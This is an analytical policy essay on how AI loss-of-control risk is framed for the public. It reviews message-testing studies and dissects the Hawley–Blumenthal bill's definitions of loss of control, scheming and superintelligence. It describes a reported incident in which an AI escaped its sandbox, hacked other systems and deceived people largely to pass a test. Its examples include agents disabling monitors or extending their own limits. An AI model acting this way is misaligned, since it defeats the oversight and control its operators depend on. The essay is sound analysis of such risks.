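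The label's weakness shows when people shorten the message. A petition from August 2026, *Protect people, not Big Tech's profits*, asks the public to support the Declaration but lists only its five headings. The list includes "Keep Humans in Charge" but not the off-switch or the ban on superintelligence. The Institute's own polling has a similar problem. The most popular principle, as Nguyen reports it, was that humans should stay in charge of AI *and* prevent it from harming children, families and communities. It won 80 per cent support, but a parent who had never heard of loss of control could have agreed because of the second half.

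Humans in Control, a smaller group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, states these ideas as separate principles. One is that AI should help people, not replace them. Another is that "we should not build AI we cannot control." A supporter can therefore agree with either one alone.

### Two machines

Suppose a company builds an AI that does exactly what its owners ask, and it takes most people's jobs. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute would call that an attack on human dignity, and so would Catholics who believe that people need work as well as food. The Declaration's preamble condemns it too, but none of its 33 principles clearly forbids it. The signatories want AI's benefits shared broadly and democratic support for major changes to work. A country that voted for full automation and divided the proceeds fairly would meet both conditions, at least if it could later reverse the decision. The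 coalition would then have to decide whether it had objected to the loss of work itself or only to the unfairness.

Suppose a charity builds an AI that treats patients in places that have no doctors. Nobody loses a job, the patients get better, and the builders are devout people who think every patient bears the image of God. But the AI's operators can't change its goals or switch it off. This AI would still easily meet the standard in Humans First's tagline, which Axios reported as "technology should serve humans ... not replace them". It also has no greedy owner, and its builders weren't motivated by a transhumanist creed.

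According to the original argument, the charity's machine could still be extremely dangerous. It may be helpful only because its patients so far resemble the cases it trained on, much as the agent trained to fetch a coin looked successful until researchers moved the coin. If the machine started doing harm, its operators could not stop it. Someone who knew only the word "pro-human" would probably welcome the machine, but the full Declaration rules it out because the signatories insist on an off-switch and on people's ability to override AI.

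## What do message tests show?

The prediction that many people would welcome the charity's machine is a guess, but researchers can test it. The closest tests so far are three studies of Americans published between November 2025 and August 2026. They measured which messages about AI people found compelling, agreed with or thought plausible, but not what people understood afterwards.

### Which messages make people want to act?

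In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people to see which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used a method called best-worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random. The person picked the most compelling of the four and the least compelling. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, and this method forces them to choose. The simplest way to score a message is:

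score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one that people picked as most compelling 1,400 times and least compelling 700 times would have scored 0.2.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly overall and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

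A message can come last even if people find it alarming. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores for all 18 messages add up to zero and some must be negative. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

People's concern about different dangers looks more even in surveys that ask about each one separately. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked voters when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy per cent wanted them if a company's AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 per cent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. People may care about both dangers and still pick the message about children when they have to choose.

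The ranking also depends on how well a few messages were written. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme, which was about zero without it. The result for existential risk also rests on three messages. "Existential risk" describes how bad the harm would be, not what causes it, so a low score for that theme isn't necessarily a low score for the loss-of-control argument.

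It is also unclear whether people can predict which messages will persuade them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such correlations can't show which of two messages works better. The people who rate a message highly may well be the ones it persuades, but a message with higher ratings could still persuade fewer people than another message.

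Getting people to act is harder still. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 per cent of the sample signed the real petition when given a link. Jobs, the winning theme, may pose a particular problem. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a reason for political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

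Two of the four researchers behind the 18 messages work at the Seismic Foundation, and all four want to mobilize the public over AI risk. They think existential risk did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and have no experience to compare the risk with. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. They collected the answers on 20 and 21 October 2025, almost nine months before the attack on Hugging Face gave people a real example.

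### Warnings from executives and a real example

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, suggests that the example used in a message affected how listeners responded. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which shows researchers which passages they like. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

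The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect" and write that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

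This result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' third explanation better than their first. The third is that people reject warnings of catastrophe because nothing like it has ever happened, so a true story about hacking should help. If people mainly rejected the warnings because they can't bear to think about death, as the first explanation holds, the story shouldn't have helped much.

The conservatives' reaction to the executives suggests that a populist speaker can teach them to despise the AI elite without losing much, because they already gave the elite's warnings little weight. The Hugging Face story, for example, doesn't require the audience to trust Altman.

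But the researchers also changed other things between rounds. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The new claim did much better, and did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. They also began to admit that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to scripts, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious doesn't report scores, the number of participants, or who paid for the work. A few talkative people can sway a small group, and readers can't tell whether that happened.

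The first round had another important finding. People supported six policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- reports from AI labs on worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Peter Thiel regards such an agreement as a step towards the Antichrist.

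Toscano and Stone instead showed people quotations from five public figures in random order, without naming the speakers. They surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, with a national sample and larger samples in Michigan and five Republican states. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. Forty-four per cent agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is installing a rich and powerful elite.

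These two quotations had the highest net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed). Altman's prediction of enormous gains from faster scientific progress came next at 20 points, with 38 per cent agreeing and 18 per cent disagreeing. Thirty-two per cent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreed.

None of the five quotations warns that people might lose control of AI, so the survey can't show whether such a warning would have done better or worse than Hawley's. Of the two winning quotations, the Pope's is about the conscience of AI's builders, and someone could agree with it while believing that conscientious builders would have nothing to fear. Hawley's is about power. The other three, from Altman, Andreessen and Trump's adviser David Sacks, all favour AI.

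It also provides little evidence about religious messages. People agreed with the Pope's words without knowing whose they were, and the words weren't distinctly religious. Naming him might have put off some Baptists who agreed and made some indifferent Catholics pay more attention.

Toscano's Institute for Family Studies campaigns against preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Toscano and Stone disclose this and tried to word their questions neutrally. Several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of the industry. Toscano and Stone published the survey in January 2026, before the Pope's encyclical on AI, the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, so people might respond differently to the same quotations today.

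### Do people need a message in their own moral language?

People who adapt AI risk messages often assume that conservatives will listen to an argument that appeals to conservative values. Psychologists call fitting an argument to the audience's values moral reframing, and the best-known evidence for it comes from environmental politics. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that liberals tended to see the environment as a moral issue and conservatives didn't. Newspaper columns and public service announcements were mostly about harm and care, which liberals weigh more heavily. When the researchers wrote about keeping nature pure and called pollution disgusting, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

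The theory behind this work separates moral values that protect individuals (care and fairness) from those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Conservatives tend to rely on the group values more than liberals do, and populist and religious retellings of AI risk fit these values well. Hawley appeals to loyalty when he sets transhumanism against Americanism, and a sermon against idols appeals to purity and to God's authority.

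Later studies have been much less encouraging. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) tested separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot with 96 Americans, roughly two-thirds matched each message to the value it was meant to express. But in the main experiment, with 705 other Americans, none of the messages narrowed the political gap more than an ordinary environmental message did. People can apparently recognize a value in a message without being influenced by it. However, the paper cites a Turkish study that replicated the original result with the purity message.

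Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Feinberg and Willer, ran a much larger test, comparing the ten most-cited kinds of climate message on 13,544 Americans. An online summary, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, reports that the purity message raised concern about climate change more than any other, but only by about 2.5 percentage points. No message increased donations. The summary also reports that just 12 of 90 tests found a significant difference between the parties, so the purity message's small effect probably did not come from matching the values of conservatives in particular.

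Another large climate study suggests the opposite about financial action, such as donating. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 approaches, including a purity message that Feinberg and Willer helped to write. The purity message got Republicans to take financial action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

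The results may be mixed partly because people misjudge their opponents' values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 3,455 people that care and compassion was the top value of most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages that matched a person's top value helped modestly, but messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner on AI risk who assumes that every conservative wants to hear about purity or the nation could therefore do worse than one who talks about protecting people from harm.

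Religious language has had similar results. None of the three AI studies discusses how evangelicals or Catholics responded, so the nearest evidence comes from other political subjects. *The effects of religious messages and endorsements on political attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) reanalysed 43 experiments. On average, a religious message moved people's attitudes by about one percentage point, with a standard error of one point, so the true average could easily be zero. Religious messages moved attitudes only about one point more than similar secular messages, with the same standard error. Believers did not respond more strongly than other people.

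The effects varied widely around the average, from 14 points in the wrong direction to 31 points in the right one. These experiments give no general reason to expect that putting an argument in religious terms will make religious people accept it, though a particular sermon on AI might work very well.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, the closest of these subjects to AI risk. Moral arguments persuaded people but also made them see the issue in more moral terms, which may leave them less willing to compromise. Non-moral arguments also persuaded people, but without this moralizing effect. Geoffrey Miller would presumably welcome the effect, since he wants people to treat building superintelligence as evil.

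### Agreement without understanding

Large majorities of likely voters already agree with statements that sound like the original argument. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Eighty-four per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points on each.

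But the first statement combined two claims, and a person who thought Congress should monitor AI in general could agree without knowing how people might lose control of it. The second didn't specify the kind of off switch, so someone who imagined pulling a plug could give the same answer as someone who worried that an AI might copy itself to another computer. This problem is more obvious with the six policies that Engagious tested, since people who saw no risk of catastrophe also supported the kill switch.

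Most people probably don't know the first step of the argument. Battiston and colleagues asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work and rewarded correct answers. Only 24 per cent of people in the group they report chose prediction techniques, rather than a predefined set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. A person who believes that a chatbot follows predefined rules could reasonably conclude that its makers can delete any rule that causes trouble. It would then follow that only careless or wicked makers would leave a dangerous rule in place, which is the conclusion an elite frame encourages.

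The films that came up in the Engagious groups raise the same doubt. After people heard about Hugging Face, they mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and kitchen appliances turn on people. The firm accurately summarizes the incident as an AI escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and deceiving people, but leaves out the AI's motive, which was mostly to pass a badly designed test. Listeners who don't know the motive may take one from a film and conclude that the AI hated its makers.

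The script distinguished three future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. It did this better than many of the speeches and letters. The firm reports no test of whether participants could still tell the three apart an hour later.

Two other recent studies measured changes in people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk that March, asking how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and some would change their answers just because they had spent an evening on the subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a better design, in which people answered questions,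 read one of five packets of text and answered again. The "Doomsday" packet contained articles about severe risks to society. But a reader could become much more worried after reading it and still be unable to explain what might go wrong.

Voters could support AI inspections without understanding the technical risks, as passengers support aircraft inspections without understanding metal fatigue. But aircraft inspectors have decades of experience and know what to look for, while AI inspection is new and people still disagree about what it should cover. So voters who think the danger is a wicked company may be satisfied with a rule that checks only the company.

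### An experiment on understanding

An experiment could measure understanding and persuasion separately. Researchers would recruit evangelicals, Catholics and people with no religion, and randomly give each person one of five texts. One would explain the original argument plainly. Three would retell it as different stories, one about idols, one about a transhumanist elite, and one about family and work. The fifth would cover an unrelated topic, to show what people already knew. The four AI texts would be equally long, describe the same incident and ask for the same policy. Researchers would need several versions of each, so that one badly written sentence couldn't determine how well a story appeared to work.

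The groups would have to be fairly large. If 40 per cent of one text's readers passed a test of understanding and 50 per cent of another's did, researchers would need about 390 readers of each text for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would mean nearly 2,000 people from each religious group.

After reading, people would first explain in their own words how AI might cause a disaster. Coders who didn't know which text each person had read would mark the answers against the five questions. A sceptic who explained the argument correctly and then rejected it would get full marks. So would someone who had read about family and work and correctly explained gradual disempowerment.

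People would then read about four machines, two belonging to a devout medical charity and two to a company that runs scams. In each pair, the operators could correct and switch off one machine but not the other. People would rate from 0 to 10 how likely each machine was to do serious harm its builders never intended. The table shows invented ratings from three kinds of reader.

| Reader | Charity, correctable | Charity, not correctable | Scammers, correctable | Scammers, not correctable | Effect of control | Effect of character |
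|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the argument | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Blames the builders | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Fears all AI | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of control is the average rating for the two machines that nobody can correct minus the average for the two that people can correct. The effect of character is the average for the scammers' machines minus the average for the charity's. All three readers would probably tell a pollster that they were worried about AI and wanted an off switch, but only the first understands that a machine can be dangerous even when its builders are good.

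Researchers should also measure what people do. At the end of the test, each person could be given links to two real petitions, one for age limits on chatbots and one for tests of whether AI systems evade control. If a frame led many people to sign only the petition for age limits, it would have moved them towards a different cause.

Finally, some participants should retell the text to somebody who hasn't read it, and that person should take the same test. Most people will hear about a letter to the president or a conference speech from a friend, a podcast or a pastor rather than read it themselves. The ministers' letter of May 2025 lost much of its meaning as soon as people began to paraphrase it. A plain explanation might score best among its first readers but be too dull or complicated for them to pass on. A story about an idol that escapes its maker's control could give first readers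 less detail and still convey more of the argument to the people they tell.

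## How does the Hawley–Blumenthal bill define loss of control?

On 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after Josh Hawley's speech against transhumanism, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate. The bill gives a seven-part definition of loss of control, which the speech had left out, and also defines scheming and superintelligence. Yet when the senators introduced it, they talked mainly about national security, civil liberties and jobs.

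### What the bill would do

The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A computer doing a billion billion operations every second would take about three years to do that many, so the threshold is meant to catch only the most powerful models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power, so a dangerous system could fall below the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

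Developers of these systems would have to take part in a testing programme that the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days. If the department asked, they would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Nobody could legally deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. According to Biometric Update, this would hurt even the largest companies, though one that expected to earn billions from a model might decide to pay, since the minimum fine comes to $365 million a year.

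The department's testers would attack the models' safeguards as skilled criminals might, arrange outside assessments where feasible, and tell each developer what risks they found. Within 360 days the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards and licensing, and would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

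If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose ways of "preventing or managing" it, "including potential nationalization". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) reports that a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would also require the department to study nationalization. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's clause, the department would only propose options and would gain no power to seize a company. Nationalization would take AI away from the tech barons Hawley distrusts, but federal engineers wouldn't know how to align a superintelligence any better than the companies' engineers do. Nationalization would make losing control less likely mainly if the government used its ownership to slow or stop the work.

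Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in testing and supply what the department requested before deploying a model, but the model wouldn't have to meet any safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) incorrectly said that it would. A developer that complied could release a model even if the model had tried to deceive every tester. In a May 2026 letter, Steve Bannon and other Trump allies asked for a stricter rule requiring government approval of each potentially dangerous system.

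### The seven-part definition

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any of the seven things in this table. The second column gives a mild, invented case of each that the wording seems to cover.

| What the system does | A mild case |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot writes 140 words when its operator asked for 100 |
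| Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | A shop's chatbot offers a discount that the shop forbids |
| Changes operating rules or safety limits without authorization | A coding agent extends its own time limit to finish a job |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | A homework tutor gives a child a recipe |
| Pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend | A game-playing agent runs to the place where a coin used to be |
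| Subverts oversight or shutdown | A coding agent turns off a monitor that keeps interrupting it |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity | None |

The clause on unintended goals describes misalignment almost exactly, and the clause on oversight and shutdown describes a failure to correct the system. The original concern combines the two, but any one of the bill's seven clauses is enough to meet its definition, even if people later regain control. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore count as loss of control.

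But ordinary malfunctions would also count as loss of control, because only the last clause mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" in that clause implies that what the other six clauses describe must also be harmful to humanity, but their plain wording doesn't require it.

The senators also never define "operators". If the word includes customers, then under a literal reading of the bill, there would be an incident whether a model helped a foreign terrorist group build a weapon or refused. Refusing would be acting contrary to an operator's instructions, which is a loss-of-control scenario, and helping would be a weaponization risk, which the bill lists separately.

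This wouldn't lead to fines for harmless bugs, because the bill punishes developers for refusing to comply, not for what their models do. But the department would have to estimate how likely each system is to cause an incident, and if an overlong answer counted, the likelihood would be close to 100 per cent for every model. Officials could avoid this problem by grading incidents by severity.

The House "kill switch" bill of July 2026 does include some measures of severity. According to Rep. Lieu's office, its possible triggers include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A minimum like that would suit a testing programme badly, because testers need to find behaviour that hasn't hurt anybody, such as a model trying and failing to disable its monitor in a laboratory.

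On most of the five questions, the definition is closer to the original argument than the speeches and letters are. The AI system does the harm, whatever its builders' motives. Elsewhere in the bill, the senators ask for assessments of "existential threats to humanity", which covers severity. They don't explain how training produces unintended goals, but officials can test for a behaviour even if the statute doesn't explain its cause. The definition leaves out passive loss of control, in which people could gradually hand everything over to AI systems even if those systems obeyed every instruction.

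### Scheming and superintelligence

The senators define scheming as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, described scheming to a Senate hearing as models knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The bill doesn't require the model to know that it is deceiving anyone, so officials could apply the definition without deciding whether a machine has a mind. A model that just got a fact wrong wouldn't be scheming, though, because it wouldn't have done so "to deceive".

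The phrase "true capabilities and objectives" also conflicts with the view that AI is merely a tool, because it implies that a machine may have objectives its makers don't know about. The bill's general definition of AI refers instead to "human-defined objectives", but both phrases can be accurate if the system is misaligned.

An AI counts as superintelligence under the bill if it has three characteristics or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

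- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended settings, towards broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human mental performance in most domains.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The bill's definition requires less ability than the usual one, because a system only has to match humans in most domains. But the senators also make danger part of the definition, so a system far smarter than any human wouldn't qualify if it couldn't modify itself.

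The bill's wording could leave a serious gap if AIs start designing their successors, because an AI that does this isn't necessarily modifying "its own functions". Hobbhahn told the senators that laboratories might have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AIs in charge of making the next AIs. The department's plan for Congress would still have to discuss "automated AI development capabilities".

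### Loss of control and lost jobs in one list

The programme would measure the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". This term covers loss of control, scheming, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", as well as attempts at any of these.

The bill therefore covers the original concern alongside misuse, concentrated power and everyday harms, but gives each its own clause. An official who cared only about jobs would still have to test for scheming. But the same kind of test can't cover all of these risks. Testers can give a model a chance to deceive them and see what it does, but they can't find out in a laboratory whether it will damage the labour market, because that depends on what employers do with it, what it costs and which rival models are on sale.

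Calling all of these "incidents" also makes it easy to summarize the bill selectively. Blumenthal's statement at the launch listed threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill for concentrating on loss of control, weaponization, infrastructure and scheming. Both lists are accurate but incomplete, and infrastructure is the only item they share.

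### Before release

Under the bill, a developer "deploys" a system by giving someone access to it "outside the custody of the developer". This includes selling access and releasing the system as open source. It doesn't include using the system inside the company, so this ban would not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The duty to take part in the programme begins earlier and covers anyone who takes steps to start a training run for an advanced system. The department could therefore probably demand information about a model before its release and fine a company that refused. But officials would need to know what to ask for, because the bill doesn't make developers announce a training run or the internal use of a new model. It also lacks a standing system for reporting incidents, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI told European regulators about the attack, according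 to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Under the Senate bill, it wouldn't have had to tell the Energy Department unless someone there asked.

This matters a great deal for superintelligence, which could escape before the company sells it to anyone. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups, including the Institute for Family Studies, asked for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Hobbhahn made a similar recommendation at the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

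### A favourable analysis and a hostile one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost any other organization. In November 2025, a member of its governance team welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe, and said these were personal views. MIRI's analysis praises the senators for asking directly about superintelligence and for keeping even nationalization as an option. It also values the precedent the bill would set by having the government impose even a small burden on developers for the sake of safety.

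MIRI's analysis criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. It also objects that the bill applies only in the United States, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. It suggests that the plan for permanent oversight should explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence. The analysis calls these issues small, which seems generous, since it also accepts that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon.

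*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, presents the bill as a threat to American leadership in AI. It argues that developers would waste time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." The article says developers would need the department's approval, but the bill doesn't require it. Ball still has a point, because a developer can't deploy a system until it has supplied the information the department requests. The bill sets no limit on the number of requests, so a hostile official could delay a release by asking for more.

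Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a short post on a chemical security blog, describes the bill more exactly as "a de facto regulatory scheme". Coyle expects it to grow into active regulation, because nothing in the text rules that out. Coyle also notes that the bill provides no new money and doesn't limit the department's freedom to share what companies give it. The lack of limits on sharing should worry people who fear losing control as well as the companies. An office that held the weights of every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and a stolen model would be very hard to recall.

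Hawley has described the bill more modestly. In September 2026 he said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Stronger in the law than in the speech

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, presents the programme as a way to track safety concerns about "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". Hawley said Congress must not put AI ahead of those three things, and Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. Neither senator mentions loss of control in his quoted statement. On X, Hawley wrote about American jobs and said the bill would ensure that AI works for Americans,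 "not the other way around". Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that when Hawley discussed AI bills that October, he again talked about workers, property rights and corporations that "do whatever they want".

The senators were open about the technical concern. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gives "loss-of-control scenarios" as the first example of what the programme would study. The senators may have thought jobs would interest more people, and the test of 18 messages a few weeks later suggests they were right. Some AI safety advocates made the same choice. In MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation names loss of control in its summary of the bill, while its president, Brad Carson, mentions AI that could surpass human intelligence and then asks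 for protection of "our national security, our families, and our workforce".

A populist speech does less damage to the argument when it accompanies a precise law. Energy Department officials would work from the bill's definitions, so they would have to look for deception and resistance to shutdown whatever Hawley had told voters. The evangelical ministers' letter lacked this protection because it created no duties.

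But the speech does influence the public debate. Reason lists loss of control among the things the programme would measure, but responds only to Hawley's claim about jobs, calling fears of imminent replacement "overblown". A reader could accept that objection and conclude that the bill was unnecessary without seeing an argument about whether people can control advanced AI.

Hawley's language moved closer to the bill after the Hugging Face attack. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack and other cases of "AI models going rogue", according to IAPP. On 30 September 2026, he chaired the hearing on rogue AI at which Hobbhahn testified. Roll Call reports that he called AI agents a product there and said their makers should be responsible if they had built them "in a reckless kind of way". This keeps people accountable for what their machines do, but a careful company could lose control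 of its AI without being reckless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested strict liability, which would make developers pay for serious harm even without proof of fault. Hawley's own summary, "if you break it, you pay for it," sounds more like Ohm's rule than a test of recklessness.

In 2025, though, most people who heard about the bill from its sponsors would have learned that it protected jobs, liberties and national security. They would have had little reason to object if Congress had weakened the definitions, because the programme could still have done everything the two senators promised in their launch statements without the clauses on loss of control and scheming.

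## Did the loss-of-control provisions survive in later bills?

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had not become law by early December 2026, but other politicians had reused its wording. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, copied its clauses on loss of control and scheming into a much larger draft in March 2026. Six months later Bernie Sanders, on the left, used some of the same words to define the superintelligence he wanted to ban. Neither text is law, though a related clause from a separate set of bills does bind AI companies in California.

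### What Blackburn copied

The draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office is titled, in shortened form, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. The initials of the full title spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. The loss-of-control provisions make up Title VI and fill about eleven of the draft's 291 pages.

Title VI matches the U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 almost word for word. Blackburn kept all seven parts of the definition of loss of control, in the same order. She also kept the definitions of scheming and superintelligence, the computing threshold, the duty to give the Energy Department code and model weights on request, the minimum fine of $1 million a day, the clause on nationalization and the seven-year limit. Title VI also has the same flaws, including the undefined term "operators" and a ban on deployment that doesn't cover internal use.

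Blackburn cut the opening "sense of Congress", a statement without legal force in which Hawley and Blumenthal explained why the country needs a testing programme as AI approaches human-level abilities. The statement listed risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets but didn't mention loss of control, so little was lost. She also cut a clause on the programme's purposes and replaced the bill's own definition of AI with one from an existing federal law. Both definitions refer to "human-defined objectives".

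The timing also changed. S. 2938 gives no starting date, so developers' duties would begin as soon as it became law. Blackburn's draft generally takes effect 180 days after enactment, but Title VI still gives the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. The department might therefore have to have the programme ready three months before any developer had to take part. The gap may be meant to give the department a head start, or the drafters may have copied the text without adjusting it.

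The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a four-page summary from Senator Blackburn's office, gives "loss-of-control scenarios" as its first example of what the programme would study. The summary doesn't mention superintelligence or nationalization.

### The other sixteen titles

According to its opening line, the draft would promote innovation and "safeguard children, creators, communities and stop censorship." For children, it includes a version of the GUARD Act and new duties for social media companies. Creators would gain rights over digital copies of their voices and faces, and developers could no longer claim that training on copyrighted work is fair use. The draft would protect communities near data centres from higher electricity prices. AI systems would undergo outside audits for what Senator Blackburn's office calls a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures".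 Large companies would also have to report every quarter how many workers they had replaced with AI.

Loss of control isn't on that list of causes, although Title VI has some of the draft's toughest penalties. The minimum penalty under Title VI is $1 million a day. By comparison, a company that failed to file a jobs report would pay at most $1 million per violation, and one whose chatbot encouraged suicide would pay at most $100,000 per offence.

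The titles also rest on different ideas of why an AI behaves badly. Title XVI would let federal agencies buy only language models that meet certain principles, one of which rules out "intentionally coded" partisan judgments. That wording suggests someone put the bias there on purpose. Title VI covers a system that pursues goals nobody intended. Both can happen, but a voter who heard only about woke AI would come away thinking that AI systems do what their builders secretly want.

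The difference matters in court under Title VII, which would let people sue over a defective design but defines design by a product's "intended or known" characteristics. A developer could argue that a goal nobody had intended or noticed was not part of the design. That argument might fail, because victims could still sue over an unreasonably dangerous product. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and Title VI is the part of the draft that would have testers look for such goals beforehand.

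### What a package does to the bargaining

Including a provision in a larger bill can help it pass when few voters ask for it. A senator who badly wants the child-safety titles has to accept Title VI with them. But the senator's opponents can then defeat Title VI by defeating the whole bill, without having to argue against Title VI itself.

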